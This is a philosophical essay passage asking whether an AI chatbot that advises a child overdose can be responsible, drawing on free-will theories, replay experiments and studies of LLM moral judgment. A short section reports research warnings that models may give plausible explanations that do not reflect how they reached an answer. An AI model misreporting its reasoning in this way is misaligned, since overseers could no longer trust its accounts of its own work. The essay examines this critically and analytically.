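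List can reply that the coarser description does not come from ignorance. Someone who knows the seed can still ask what the chatbot's higher-level state allowed, and the answer will not change. Similarly, programmers describe what an application does without mentioning the currents in the chips, even though they could measure them. The biologist and determinist Jerry Coyne calls List's position "frankly dualist" in *Once more* (2019), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, as if it made the choosing agent independent of physics. That charge is hard to apply to software, because nobody thinks a higher-level description introduces a second substance.

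Still, it is easy to get alternatives by leaving out details. A roulette wheel has 37 or 38 possible results if we ignore the exact speed of the ball, but it doesn't choose among them. The difference between the wheel and a free agent must therefore come from List's other conditions. The chatbot's alternatives also depend on its decoding settings. At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so leaving it out no longer gives the chatbot two possible answers. It would be very odd if an engineer could take away a system's free will by changing the temperature. List can avoid this conclusion by using a still coarser description that also ignores the exact wording of the question or the rounding. But then the number of alternatives the chatbot has depends on how much detail we agree to ignore.

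The condition of causal control is more useful here. List explains it with two tests. The agent would not have performed the action without the mental state, and it would have performed the action again with the same state in other similar circumstances. In the rare version, the chatbot's state just before it gives the dose leads to the safe dose in 9,998 of 10,000 fresh-seed reruns, so it fails the second test. The best explanation for why the chatbot gave 50 rather than 5 is that the draw happened to land in a sliver of the line. In the systematic version, the state at that point leads to the overdose 93% of the time, so the draw explains very little. The explanation must lie in the model or its instructions, and it might involve something like a false belief, perhaps about the strength of the medicine.

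By List's standards, the systematic overdose is more plausibly something the chatbot did under its own control, while the rare one looks more like a slip of the tongue. Exact replay can't distinguish the two. It also doesn't make the chatbot comparable to a chess computer, because rerunning billions of multiplications reproduces the answer without making it easier to understand.

None of this will satisfy van Inwagen, who wants to know whether the chatbot could have said "5" with everything as it actually was. Exact replay shows that it couldn't. List gives a good account of why we still talk about options when we explain what agents do. But he hasn't shown that the chatbot had an option in the sense the consequence argument rules out, and it's doubtful that anyone could. Almost 60% of professional philosophers in a survey List cites described themselves as compatibilists, so most of them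 presumably think responsibility doesn't require such an option.

### Rolling back the universe

Libertarians, the incompatibilists who believe in free will, must hold that at least some human choices are undetermined. Van Inwagen is a libertarian, but he also devised one of the best-known arguments that indeterminism doesn't help. Buchak quotes and analyses it in *Free Acts and Chance*. In it, Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing about the world at that moment determines what she will do. She lies. God then returns the universe to exactly its state before her decision a thousand times, and each time lets events run again.

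Since nothing determines her decision, Alice will lie in some replays and tell the truth in others. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of lies to settle as the number of replays grows. In Buchak's illustration, Alice has lied 35 times after 100 replays, 326 times after 1,000 and 3,076 times after 10,000, which suggests that the proportion is approaching 30%. Suppose God is about to start the next replay. It seems that there is a 30% chance that Alice will lie, and that nothing more can be said about what she will do. But the original decision and every replay start from the same state. If the next decision is a matter of chance, so was the original, and it was no more up to Alice than the toss of a biased coin.

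Some libertarians reply that Alice herself, not any event in her brain, causes the decision. Speaks (2009) describes van Inwagen's answer in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*. If the replays are run again, Alice will sometimes cause the brain event that leads to a lie and sometimes the one that leads to the truth, and which one she causes next still looks random. Van Inwagen still believes in free will and calls it a mystery.

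The fresh-seed reruns of the pharmacy chatbot look a lot like this story. The investigators return the system to the same point 10,000 times, the answers differ, and the share of overdoses settles at 0.02% or 93%. Exact replay looks like another of van Inwagen's thought experiments, in which history repeats itself in every detail however many times God returns a deterministic universe to noon on 11 March 1893.

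A fresh-seed rerun is not strictly a rollback, because God restores the complete state of the universe, while the investigators restore everything except the seed. Alice's answers differ even though each replay starts from the same state, whereas the chatbot's answers differ because the seed has changed. The failure rate therefore measures how the answer varies across seeds and is no evidence that the original answer was undetermined.

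### Three replies to the rollback argument

Buchak objects to the claim that the proportion of lies would settle down. Van Inwagen relies on the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in a long series of tosses will almost certainly approach the coin's probability of landing heads. The law applies only if there is such a probability, and the argument was supposed to establish whether Alice's lie has one. Without that assumption, Alice might lie once, tell the truth in the next 9 replays, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing forever between about one eleventh and ten elevenths. Libertarians can say that free acts have no definite probability before the agent performs them.

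*A New Role for Rollbacks* argues that free will requires both indeterminism and some events that have no definite probability under the laws of nature. A language model's softmax function assigns an exact probability to every token before each draw, so we don't have to infer from reruns that these probabilities exist. If the paper's argument is correct, a language model that samples its tokens in the usual way doesn't meet the requirements for free will, whatever the source of its random numbers.

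Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, accepts that the proportions of each outcome would settle if a choice were replayed many times, but denies that this threatens control. He imagines three people on their way to important meetings who each come across an assault and stop to help. In the replays, Anne helps about half the time, which fits her commitments because she is torn between helping and going to her meeting. Jan also helps about half the time, although she firmly believes that she should help and has resolved always to do so. Stan shares Jan's convictions and helps in 978 replays out of 1,000. Cogley judges control by whether the pattern of choices fits the agent's commitments, so he concludes that Anne and Stan are in control of what they do, while Jan suffers from weakness of will.

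By this standard, a chatbot committed to giving safe doses resembles Stan in the rare version, with 9,998 safe answers out of 10,000. In the systematic version, it does even worse than Jan. But if the systematic chatbot has come to "believe" that 50 millilitres is the right dose, its answers fit that belief well, and it is a well-controlled system with a dangerous error. We can't tell from the failure rate alone which description is correct. Both descriptions also assume that the chatbot has commitments, which Keshet denies.

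Alexander Pruss raises a more general objection in *The replay argument against agential control* (2022). A long series of replays can end in only three ways: the proportion settles somewhere between 0 and 1, the agent does the same thing every time, or the proportion never settles. These can't all be evidence against control, because if every possible result of an experiment lowered our confidence in a hypothesis, we could lower it without doing the experiment. Pruss thinks that doing the same thing every time counts against control, because it suggests compulsion. A proportion that never settles is just disorder, which is no sign of control either. It follows that a proportion that settles between 0 and 1 must be neutral or even count in favour of control, which is the opposite of what van Inwagen claimed.

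A hundred identical exact replays differ from Pruss's case of compulsion, because the results of his replays could have varied. Once investigators have fixed the seed and everything else, an excellent medical chatbot and a broken one would both repeat themselves perfectly, so the repetition is no evidence about which one we have. Identical answers across fresh seeds would be informative, though it isn't obvious that they would point to compulsion. A commenter on Pruss's post suggested that a man might freely save his wife's life in every replay. Pruss answered that if the man has no good reason to do anything else, he isn't really choosing. On that view, a chatbot that gave the right dose all 10,000 times would show no sign of choice, even though it is the one parents would want.

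### Replacing the seed with physical noise

Suppose the chain replaces its pseudorandom generator with a chip that gets its numbers from a quantum process. Shabo imagines a similar device, the Randomizer. When a woman called Clara turns its key, either a red or a white light comes on, with equal probability. He calls the results truly random because they don't follow from the past and the laws of nature, and because nobody affects which light comes on. Even if it is up to Clara whether she turns the key, she has no control over which light she gets.

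With the noise chip, the chatbot's tokens have the same probabilities as before, and its failure rate is still 0.02% or 93%. From the answers alone, it would be practically impossible for parents or anyone else to tell which source the chain was using. But the consequence argument now fails at line 1, because the starting state no longer determines the answer. When the chatbot began to reply, both doses were possible in the strict sense that van Inwagen requires.

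It's hard to see what the chatbot gains from the noise chip. Van Inwagen describes an undecided woman, Jane, who will confess to a lie if a pulse in her brain goes left at a fork and stay silent if it goes right. If nothing determines which way the pulse goes, he can't see how it could be up to Jane. The case for choice is weaker still with the noise chip, because the chip isn't even part of the process that works out the dose. It supplies a number to a system that would have used any other number in the same way.

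Being able to replay an output exactly doesn't prove that it was inevitable when the parent typed the question, because replay depends on what was recorded. If the chain's software records each number the chip produces, investigators can feed the same numbers back into the model and get the same answer every time, even though nothing had determined that answer in advance. If nobody records the numbers, an exact replay is impossible, although the chatbot works the same way.

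Ordinary systems may already combine the two designs. Operating systems commonly produce seeds from unpredictable hardware signals. If some of those signals are truly random, the overdose was undetermined until the software picked the seed and determined from then on. The two designs then differ metaphysically only in whether chance enters once, before the first token, or again at every token, and it would be strange if the chatbot's blameworthiness depended on that.

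### What ordinary people think

Philosophers on both sides of the debate over whether free will is compatible with determinism often claim that common sense agrees with them, and around the turn of the century some began to test this. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes ordinary people's views on the question as a major focus of this work. In a 2007 study by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe, participants read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. When some were asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. Others read about a particular man in the same universe who kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary, and 72% of them said he was fully morally responsible.

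People's answers thus seem to depend heavily on how the experimenter presents the question. A jury that hears about an injured child is roughly in the position of the people who read about the murderer, while a reader of a technical report on replay is closer to the people who got the abstract question.

*Freedom and Chance* (Carstensen 2021) reports two experiments. In the first, lay people generally thought that determinism rules out free will and that chance does not, so they side with van Inwagen on the consequence argument but are less troubled than he is by the rollback. The second compared people who believe that everything is physical with people who believe in a separate mind or soul. The groups seemed to disagree at first, but much of the difference arose because those with more physicalist beliefs tended to misunderstand determinism as meaning that thoughts have no effect on what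 people do. Once Carstensen corrected for this, the difference disappeared, and both groups found free will incompatible with determinism. Carstensen and three colleagues published a paper on this agreement between dualists and physicalists in 2025.

Exact replay could easily lead to the same misunderstanding, because "the seed and the inputs fixed the answer" may sound as if the model's processing of the question made no difference. That processing also helped fix the answer, and a better model with the same seed might well have given the right dose.

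Much less is known about how people apply these ideas to machines. Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, gave 25 people in Spain two short descriptions of a man called John in a self-driving car, one in which he was touching the steering wheel and one in which he wasn't. Participants answered yes or no to whether John, or the car, had acted freely. They attributed free will to John more consistently than to the car, and the reported difference was statistically significant (p < 0.002). But this was a very small convenience sample, and participants weren't asked about determinism. The descriptions also differed in whether John was touching the wheel, so some participants may simply have been saying who was driving.

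There is stronger evidence that people judge machines by different standards. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes earlier research that compared reactions to humans and machines in more than 80 randomised experiments. The researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by the outcome and pay more attention to intention when they judge humans. If this holds for chatbots, the public may condemn the pharmacy chatbot equally in both versions of the case, since the child suffers the same injury. They may care about the failure rate mainly when they judge the people who decided to launch the chatbot.

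## Can a system with fixed outputs respond to reasons?

Frankfurt's story about Black and Jones suggests that people can be responsible without having had an alternative, but it doesn't explain what responsibility does require. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed an answer based on how the process behind an action would have responded to other reasons. Investigators can test this for the pharmacy chatbot by adding new facts to the parent's question and running the model again.

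### Guidance control

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. A person with regulative control could really have chosen and done something else. A person with guidance control may have had no such option, but the mechanism that led to their action, such as ordinary deliberation, was their own and was moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control, so he can leave open whether determinism takes away people's alternatives.

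*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) defines the two parts of responsiveness. Receptivity is the ability to recognise facts as reasons, and reactivity is the ability to choose and act on those reasons. A mechanism is regularly receptive if the agent recognises sufficient reasons to act differently in some possible situations where the same kind of mechanism operates. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. A mechanism is weakly reactive if, in at least one possible situation, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.

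Todd and Tognazzini illustrate receptivity with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. A receptive buyer would recognise a price of $5 million as a good reason not to buy. If the buyer recognised this but saw nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, the pattern would make no sense, and we should doubt that the buyer is responsible for the purchase.

Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity, because people who knowingly do wrong recognise a good reason and fail to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a dance too much to leave when she hears that her mother is badly injured. She knows she ought to go, but she would stop dancing only for $1,000 or more. Because that offer would move her, she can act on reasons and may be responsible for staying.

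Fischer and Ravizza think one such reaction is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one reason, it can react to any. This has an awkward result in Alfred Mele's example of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years but who would run out if the house were on fire. On the original theory, Fred can be responsible for staying at home. Fischer has since said he is open to a stricter requirement.

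The mechanism must also be the agent's own, and Fischer lists three conditions for this. The agent must see that its choices have effects in the world, accept that it is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and base this view of itself on the evidence. Most people come to meet these conditions gradually as they grow up.

### Why one fixed answer is not enough to judge by

Fischer uses the other situations in these definitions to describe a disposition of the process that actually took place, so they don't have to be open to the agent. Sugar in a dry jar is soluble, even though it can't dissolve there. Similarly, the chatbot may respond to reasons even though it repeats the overdose in a hundred exact replays, because each replay gives it the same reasons.

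The *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes an oddity in this account that McKenna and Russell noticed. Suppose we blame a causally determined agent for ignoring a moral reason. It would always ignore that reason in exactly the same circumstances, so our evidence that it can react has to come from its reactions to other reasons. Investigators who replay an AI system's output exactly face the same problem. Repeating the original run only reproduces the failure, so they have to change the input to learn more.

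### A test with invented numbers

Suppose investigators keep the weights, the hidden instructions and the decoding settings fixed, and add one fact at a time to the parent's question. They run each version of the question with 1,000 new seeds. To measure receptivity, they count the answers that mention the added fact as a reason to give less medicine or none. To measure reactivity, they count the answers with safe advice, which means 5 millilitres in most rows and no paracetamol if the child is allergic to it. The table gives invented results for two chatbots, A and B, both with the same 93% failure rate as the systematic version.

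| Fact added to the question | A mentions it as a reason | A gives safe advice | B mentions it as a reason | B gives safe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70 | – | 70 |
| The bottle is blue | 0 | 72 | 0 | 69 |
| The child weighs 10 kg | 960 | 90 | 940 | 910 |
| The label says never to give more than 5 ml | 980 | 110 | 970 | 950 |
| The child is allergic to paracetamol | 990 | 970 | 15 | 10 |

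Chatbot A nearly always mentions the child's weight but usually still recommends the overdose. The rise from 70 safe answers to 90 could easily be chance. The rise to 110 with the label warning is probably real, but it is small. So A seems receptive to both facts but hardly reactive to either. It reacts to the allergy, which is enough for weak reactivity. If a system that can react to one reason can react to any, A could also have reacted to the weight and the label.

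That is hard to accept when more than 900 reruns with the weight and nearly 900 with the label warning are evidence against it. Defenders of the theory can reply that someone can have a capacity without using it, as Matilda does. But we believe Matilda could have left because we know a lot about how people like her behave, and the grid is the corresponding evidence about A. It would be better to report reactivity separately for each kind of reason.

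Chatbot B has the opposite problem. It handles the weight and the label well but almost never recognises the allergy as a reason. In a similar human case described by Todd and Tognazzini, Tony slaps someone to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably not this victim's. Fischer and Ravizza don't require perfect receptivity, so Tony can pass their test, although it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see.

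As one repair, Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that the agent could recognise the reason that was actually present. Investigators would then give most weight to changes close to the real case. If the injured child had no allergy, B's failure to respond to allergies is irrelevant to this overdose. If she had one, investigators should also try penicillin and ibuprofen, to find out whether B misses one fact or a whole type of reason.

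The grid would need more rows to cover the full definition. Investigators could look for an understandable pattern by trying every weight from 5 to 30 kilograms. A chatbot that gave the right dose at 10 and 12 kilograms but ten times too much at 11 would lack such a pattern, like the buyer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. Investigators would also need to test a plainly moral reason, such as a parent's admission that the child isn't ill and that the medicine is meant to keep her quiet.

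### Is the seed part of the mechanism?

If the investigators had kept the original seed in every run, only the parent's words would have changed, but the results could have been misleading. In the rare version, the overdose required a draw above 0.9998. Suppose the remark about the blue bottle made the chatbot's answer one token longer before the dose. The decoder would then pick the dose with the next number in the series, which has a 99.98% chance of giving "5". The overdose would almost certainly disappear, and the chatbot would appear to have reacted to the colour of the bottle.

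Fischer and Ravizza can exclude this case, because weak reactivity requires the agent to act differently *for* the reason in question. Fischer also distinguishes the ability to do otherwise from the mere possibility that something else happens, perhaps through a random process, and a lucky draw provides only that possibility.

If the seed is not part of the mechanism, responsiveness becomes a matter of probability. The label warning raises A's rate of safe advice by about four percentage points, from 7% to 11%. The original definition requires only that the agent act on the reason in some possible situation. A chatbot that samples its tokens nearly always meets this requirement, because softmax assigns every token a probability above zero, so some seed nearly always produces the safe dose. Anyone who applies the theory to chatbots therefore has to decide how large a change is enough, because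 the theory doesn't specify a threshold.

With the seed left out, the rare version's mechanism responds to reasons very well, so guidance control seems to cover its two overdoses in 10,000 as well as its safe answers. List's condition of causal control gave the opposite result. We can't treat the overdoses as misfires from outside the responsive mechanism, like a twitch of a surgeon's hand. A twitch bypasses the surgeon's deliberation, whereas the chatbot's 9,998 safe answers also depend on draws, and we can't count the draw as part of the mechanism only when the answer is good.

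Critics have long complained that Fischer and Ravizza can draw the boundaries of a mechanism wherever they like. According to the *Supplement to Compatibilism*, they have "no principled basis for mechanism individuation". The complaint arose from their example of Brown, who is addicted to a drug called Plezu and resists it only when he has a very strong reason, which gives him extra energy or focus. Fischer and Ravizza say a different mechanism is at work when he resists. McKenna asks why it couldn't be the same mechanism, reacting only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza can't easily agree, because then a single reaction would no longer show a general capacity to react.

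Two other philosophers have suggested solutions. Ishtiyaque Haji identifies the mechanism by the desire that leads to the action, the source of that desire's strength, and the agent's values. Carl Ginet would drop mechanisms and ask whether the agent, as it actually was, responded to reasons. Fischer finds Ginet's idea attractive but suspects it faces the same difficulty, since we would have to say which features belong to the agent "as it actually was".

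For a chatbot, we can at least list what might count as the mechanism: the weights alone, or the weights plus some or all of the hidden instructions, the decoding settings and the seed. The choice can change whether the mechanism counts as responsive to reasons. Suppose the pharmacy chain's hidden instructions are to quote a standard dose and never adjust it. The weights alone might respond very well to information about a child's body weight, while the weights and instructions together do not.

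There is a good reason to leave out the seed: Fischer and Ravizza's definitions refer to a *kind* of mechanism, which must be able to operate again in other situations. The weights, instructions and settings stay the same from one parent to the next, while the seed normally changes with every request. Fischer also believes that this sort of control is compatible with indeterminism, so he need not think that a random draw by itself undermines it. This doesn't settle whether to include the chain's instructions. Investigators can run the grid with and without them and report both results, which also helps to separate the chain's contribution from the developer's.

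### What tests of real models have found

*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter 2024) was an early attempt to apply these ideas to language models. Porter gave models moral dilemmas at temperature zero, then introduced personal relationships or social pressure. The models adjusted their judgments, and they also revised inconsistent choices. Porter concluded that deterministic systems can show features of compatibilist free will. However, only unchanged decisions would have counted against the hypothesis. A model that changes its judgment under social pressure may be responding badly to reasons. Any test of this kind also needs irrelevant changes for comparison, such as the blue bottle.

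Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made measurements much closer to the grid. They tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule. They altered the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family members. Each model answered every version 60 times at temperature 1, with varied wording and order of options. The researchers measured how much each alteration changed the probability of choosing the rule-breaking option. Most of the shifts were towards breaking the rule, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

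A survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size. Family ties moved people most, by 12.2 points, and explicit benefits least, by 8.3, whereas most models reacted most strongly to the benefits. So the models respond to the same kinds of facts as people do, but to different degrees. This doesn't prove good moral judgment, because people disagree about whether it is more acceptable to break rules for family. Sauter and Schirmer could also raise or lower a model's sensitivity by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, which suggests that the sensitivity has an identifiable basis inside the model.

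A responsive mechanism should also ignore facts that are not reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They asked four models who was at fault, then asked again after changing the text without changing the conflict. Small edits, such as a different location or time of day, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than random variation, because 4–13% of verdicts changed even when the text was identical. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

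The verdicts changed even more when the researchers changed the form of the request, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions within the prompt. Verdicts under the structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. Some of the changes caused by point of view may be defensible, since the way people tell a story can be evidence about them. It is much harder to see how the position of an instruction could affect who was at fault.

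Two other studies seem to disagree about the effect of distractions. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant material in the prompt can shift models' moral judgments by 30% or more in some cases, even where the right answer is fairly clear. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, found that eight newer models named much the same morally relevant features with or without such distractions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the lists of features made with and without distractions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69.

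The two results may be compatible, because Kilov and colleagues asked the models only to list features, not to decide what to do. A model that lists the same features but changes its verdict would resemble chatbot A, with good receptivity and unreliable reactivity. But the studies used different methods, so their results shouldn't be treated as parts of one experiment. Kilov and colleagues also warn that a model could score perfectly by producing the same vague list every time.

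Investigators need to look at what a system does as well as what it writes. As *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out, a system can generate the sentence "action A is better than action B" without carrying out either action. The pharmacy chatbot can only give advice, so investigators can test only its words. The agent version might write that an allergic child must not have paracetamol and then order a bottle.

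### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

The grid treats an answer that mentions the child's weight as a sign that the chatbot recognised the weight as a reason, but this is only an approximation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation that played no part in producing its verdict. They also found that letting models reason explicitly before answering made their verdicts only slightly more stable. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) likewise warns that a system trained to be transparent might learn to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect its internal processing.

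Reruns can expose some false explanations. If the chatbot says it chose 50 millilitres because of the child's weight, investigators can change the weight from 10 to 30 kilograms. If the dose stays the same and the chatbot still cites the weight, the weight did not determine the dose. A fact can also change the advice without appearing in the explanation. When the rerun results conflict with the chatbot's explanation, the rerun results deserve more trust.

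Spizzirri adds that good behaviour under training conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new ones. A developer has probably trained its model on many questions about allergies and few about, say, a grandmother who has already given a dose from a bottle with a foreign label. The less familiar questions are a better test of whether the chatbot responds to reasons or only to familiar warnings.

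### Imitation and deference

Keshet denies that language models recognise reasons as reasons, and a perfect score on the grid would not persuade him otherwise. He compares a person who mistakenly believes there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks a model's words are like that reading. A model may assert that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two.

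The last claim can be tested by showing a model both statements and asking it to reconsider, roughly as Porter did, but the claim about meaning can't be tested. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a system's states are about something if they play the right role in how it works, much as a company can have intentions. Keshet replies to such views that playing the right role is not enough, because the states must also mean something to the system itself. He and Gudmunsen could agree on every number in the grid and still disagree about whether the chatbot recognised anything.

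Gudmunsen objects for a different reason. He thinks a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that many machines would still not be responsible because they rely on moral deference, taking their moral judgments from someone else. If the chatbot avoids overdoses only because its developer trained it to follow a rule, the moral judgment seems to belong to the developer.

Investigators can test a chatbot on cases where a rule no longer serves its purpose. Suppose the rule is to recommend the dose on the label, and the parent says the child had a full dose an hour ago. A chatbot that only applied the rule would recommend another dose, while one that responded to the reason behind it would tell the parent to wait. Passing such tests can't prove that the chatbot doesn't defer at all, since the developer may have trained it on these cases too. But people also learn their morality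 from others, so the objection needs more than the fact that the chatbot's standards came from outside.

### Ownership and blame

Many chatbots can produce the sentence "I gave you the wrong dose, and that was my fault". That isn't enough to make the mechanism the chatbot's own in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, because an agent must base its view of itself on evidence. The pharmacy chatbot receives no information about what happens to the children whose parents it advises. An agent that could read delivery records and complaints would be better able to connect its outputs with their effects.

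The requirement that agents regard themselves as fair targets of blame raises problems even for humans. Mele describes Phil, who stops seeing himself this way after meeting a persuasive philosopher but otherwise seems fully responsible. Fischer is willing to consider dropping the requirement. There is a strong reason to drop it for AI systems, because otherwise a developer could exempt a model from responsibility by training it to deny that it was ever at fault.

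Another doubt is whether blaming something that can't suffer has any point. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, notes that people can't observe one another's reasons directly, so praise and blame mostly shape behaviour. Someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house may keep the next promise only to avoid the friend's resentment. If we require only this kind of compliance from people, a robot that reliably followed moral rules would meet the same standard. Humans need to feel hurt by disapproval to learn to comply, but a robot might not need to. Gogoshin accepts that this standard falls well short of full moral autonomy.

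It also leaves out much of what people want from blame. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) surveys theories of blame's purpose and assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame in the traditional sense. One is Miranda Fricker's theory that the purpose of blame is to make wrongdoers feel remorse, a painful awareness of what they have done. A chatbot without feelings can't feel remorse. On other theories, blame is a protest that may also be meant to get acknowledgement from the wider community, so blaming a chatbot could have a point even if it felt nothing.

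Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent doesn't have to be conscious, because people competently judge which non-humans are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. This shows that people don't check for consciousness first, but consciousness could still be necessary, since a necessary condition can be hard to verify.

Tigard separates several kinds of responsibility. One depends on an agent's character, another on its regard for others, and a third, answerability, on its judgments about reasons. An AI system might qualify for one and not the others. Answerability looks the most promising for a chatbot, since anyone can ask it why it recommended 50 millilitres. But its reply has little value unless reruns show that the stated reasons affected the dose.

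Answering for a mistake usually also involves doing better next time. If the parent reports the injury in the same conversation, the chatbot will probably apologise and give the correct dose. But if investigators load the original log, the same weights produce the overdose again, and in the systematic version the next parent will probably get it too. The apology would make a difference to that parent only if the chatbot stored the correction and used it in later conversations, or if someone at the chain or the developer fixed the fault.

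## Does it matter that someone designed the system to be as it is?

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot responded well to every kind of reason and explained its advice honestly. Someone could still defend it by pointing out that other people made it that way. The weights that led to the overdose came from a training process that the developer set up for its own purposes, and the chatbot had no say in it. We might defend a victim of brainwashing in a similar way. Philosophers have used invented stories about brainwashing and design to work out when this defence succeeds.

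### Ann, Beth and Ernie

Mele's best-known pair of examples, from 1995, is about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it.

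Mele holds that Ann is autonomous (roughly, self-governing) and that Beth is not. Their present psychology is no different in any way that could explain this, so the difference must lie in how they acquired their values. On his account, a value is not authentically someone's own if they are compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion themselves. Compulsion requires, among other things, that the person cannot get rid of the value or seriously weaken it.

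Beth had other values before she was brainwashed, but the person in Mele's later zygote argument never did. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of the universe and its laws, so she can work out which arrangement of atoms in a zygote will grow into a person who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary, and it becomes Ernie, who is rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks it over and decides to do exactly what Diana predicted.

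The argument has two premises. The first is that Ernie is not responsible for what he did. The second is that there is no difference significant for responsibility between the origin of Ernie's zygote and that of any normal zygote in a deterministic universe. If both are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. Mele thinks compatibilists should reject the first premise.

### Pereboom's four cases

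The philosopher Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion more gradually. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. Plum can generally adjust his behaviour to moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him. Only the cause of his selfish reasoning changes:

1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain as an adult, at the time of the killing.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would one day decide to kill White.
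3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly to reason this way, when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is enough to restore responsibility. It seems irrelevant, for example, whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the killing. If he is right, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.

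The pharmacy chatbot resembles Plum in more than one of these cases. The chain's hidden instructions accompany every question, so they act on the chatbot while it answers, as in Case 1. The developer's training ended earlier and is closer to Case 3 than to Case 2, because the developer mostly gave the model examples and rewarded some responses over others, without setting each tendency directly.

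Like the excuse from determinism, Pereboom's argument would excuse the engineers too, since they may be in Case 4. To excuse only the machine, we need a reason to think that design undermines responsibility more than ordinary causes do.

### A robot with every capacity

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), try to supply one. They notice that critics of robot responsibility usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and that roboticists then promise to add it to the next generation. So they grant all the capacities in advance and imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and adopts those it thinks are best supported by reasons. In their view, the robot would still not be responsible, because engineering these capacities into it is more like what happened to Beth than like the way people normally acquire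 theirs.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with the son of a tyrannical soldier. The son absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after a few years he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could shed its original values like this. Learning wouldn't help, they argue, because a robot needs some goal before it has any motivation to learn. In reinforcement learning, that goal is to maximise a reward function. Engineers install the function, the robot can't get rid of it, and it shapes whatever the robot learns later.

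A trained language model doesn't quite fit this description. The developer uses an objective to score outputs during training, but the objective is not among the five inputs that produce the chatbot's answer. After training, the chatbot has the tendencies that scored well, but it need not be pursuing a high score, just as an adult who was praised for honesty as a child need not still be honest to earn a parent's praise. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that this makes no difference, because the chatbot can't change its weights while it answers and so can't get rid of those tendencies either.

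The argument has a more serious problem, because Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compelled value doesn't have to be an agent. Evolution gave people desires for sugar and salt, to use Gudmunsen's example, and people neither chose these desires nor can get rid of them. If unchosen starting values undermine responsibility whatever their source, they undermine human responsibility too. Hakli and Mäkelä might answer that people can revise far more of their values than robots can, as the soldier's son did. But that is a difference in capacity, and they have already granted their robot every capacity.

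Courtenage, a computer scientist at the University of Westminster, also treats design as a kind of covert manipulation. People create companies for a purpose too, but he argues that this doesn't excuse companies, because they have human members who can change their policies and goals and whose wills are not products of the company's design, whereas a machine has no such members. On this view, the pharmacy chain can be to blame for the overdose while its chatbot can't, although Courtenage allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were weak enough.

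### What each reply would require of a builder

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Such an agent would be harder to build under some theories than others. His 2023 thesis examines the main replies to stories like Ernie's in more detail.

Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson accept that Ernie and Beth are responsible. Frankfurt says that everyone is the product of circumstances they didn't control, and that what counts is what a person is like now. Legal practice gives this view some support. List observes that a judge who holds someone responsible for a breach of contract doesn't require them to have controlled the whole process that formed their character. Watson adds that some histories excuse people, but only because they leave the person without something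 that responsibility requires.

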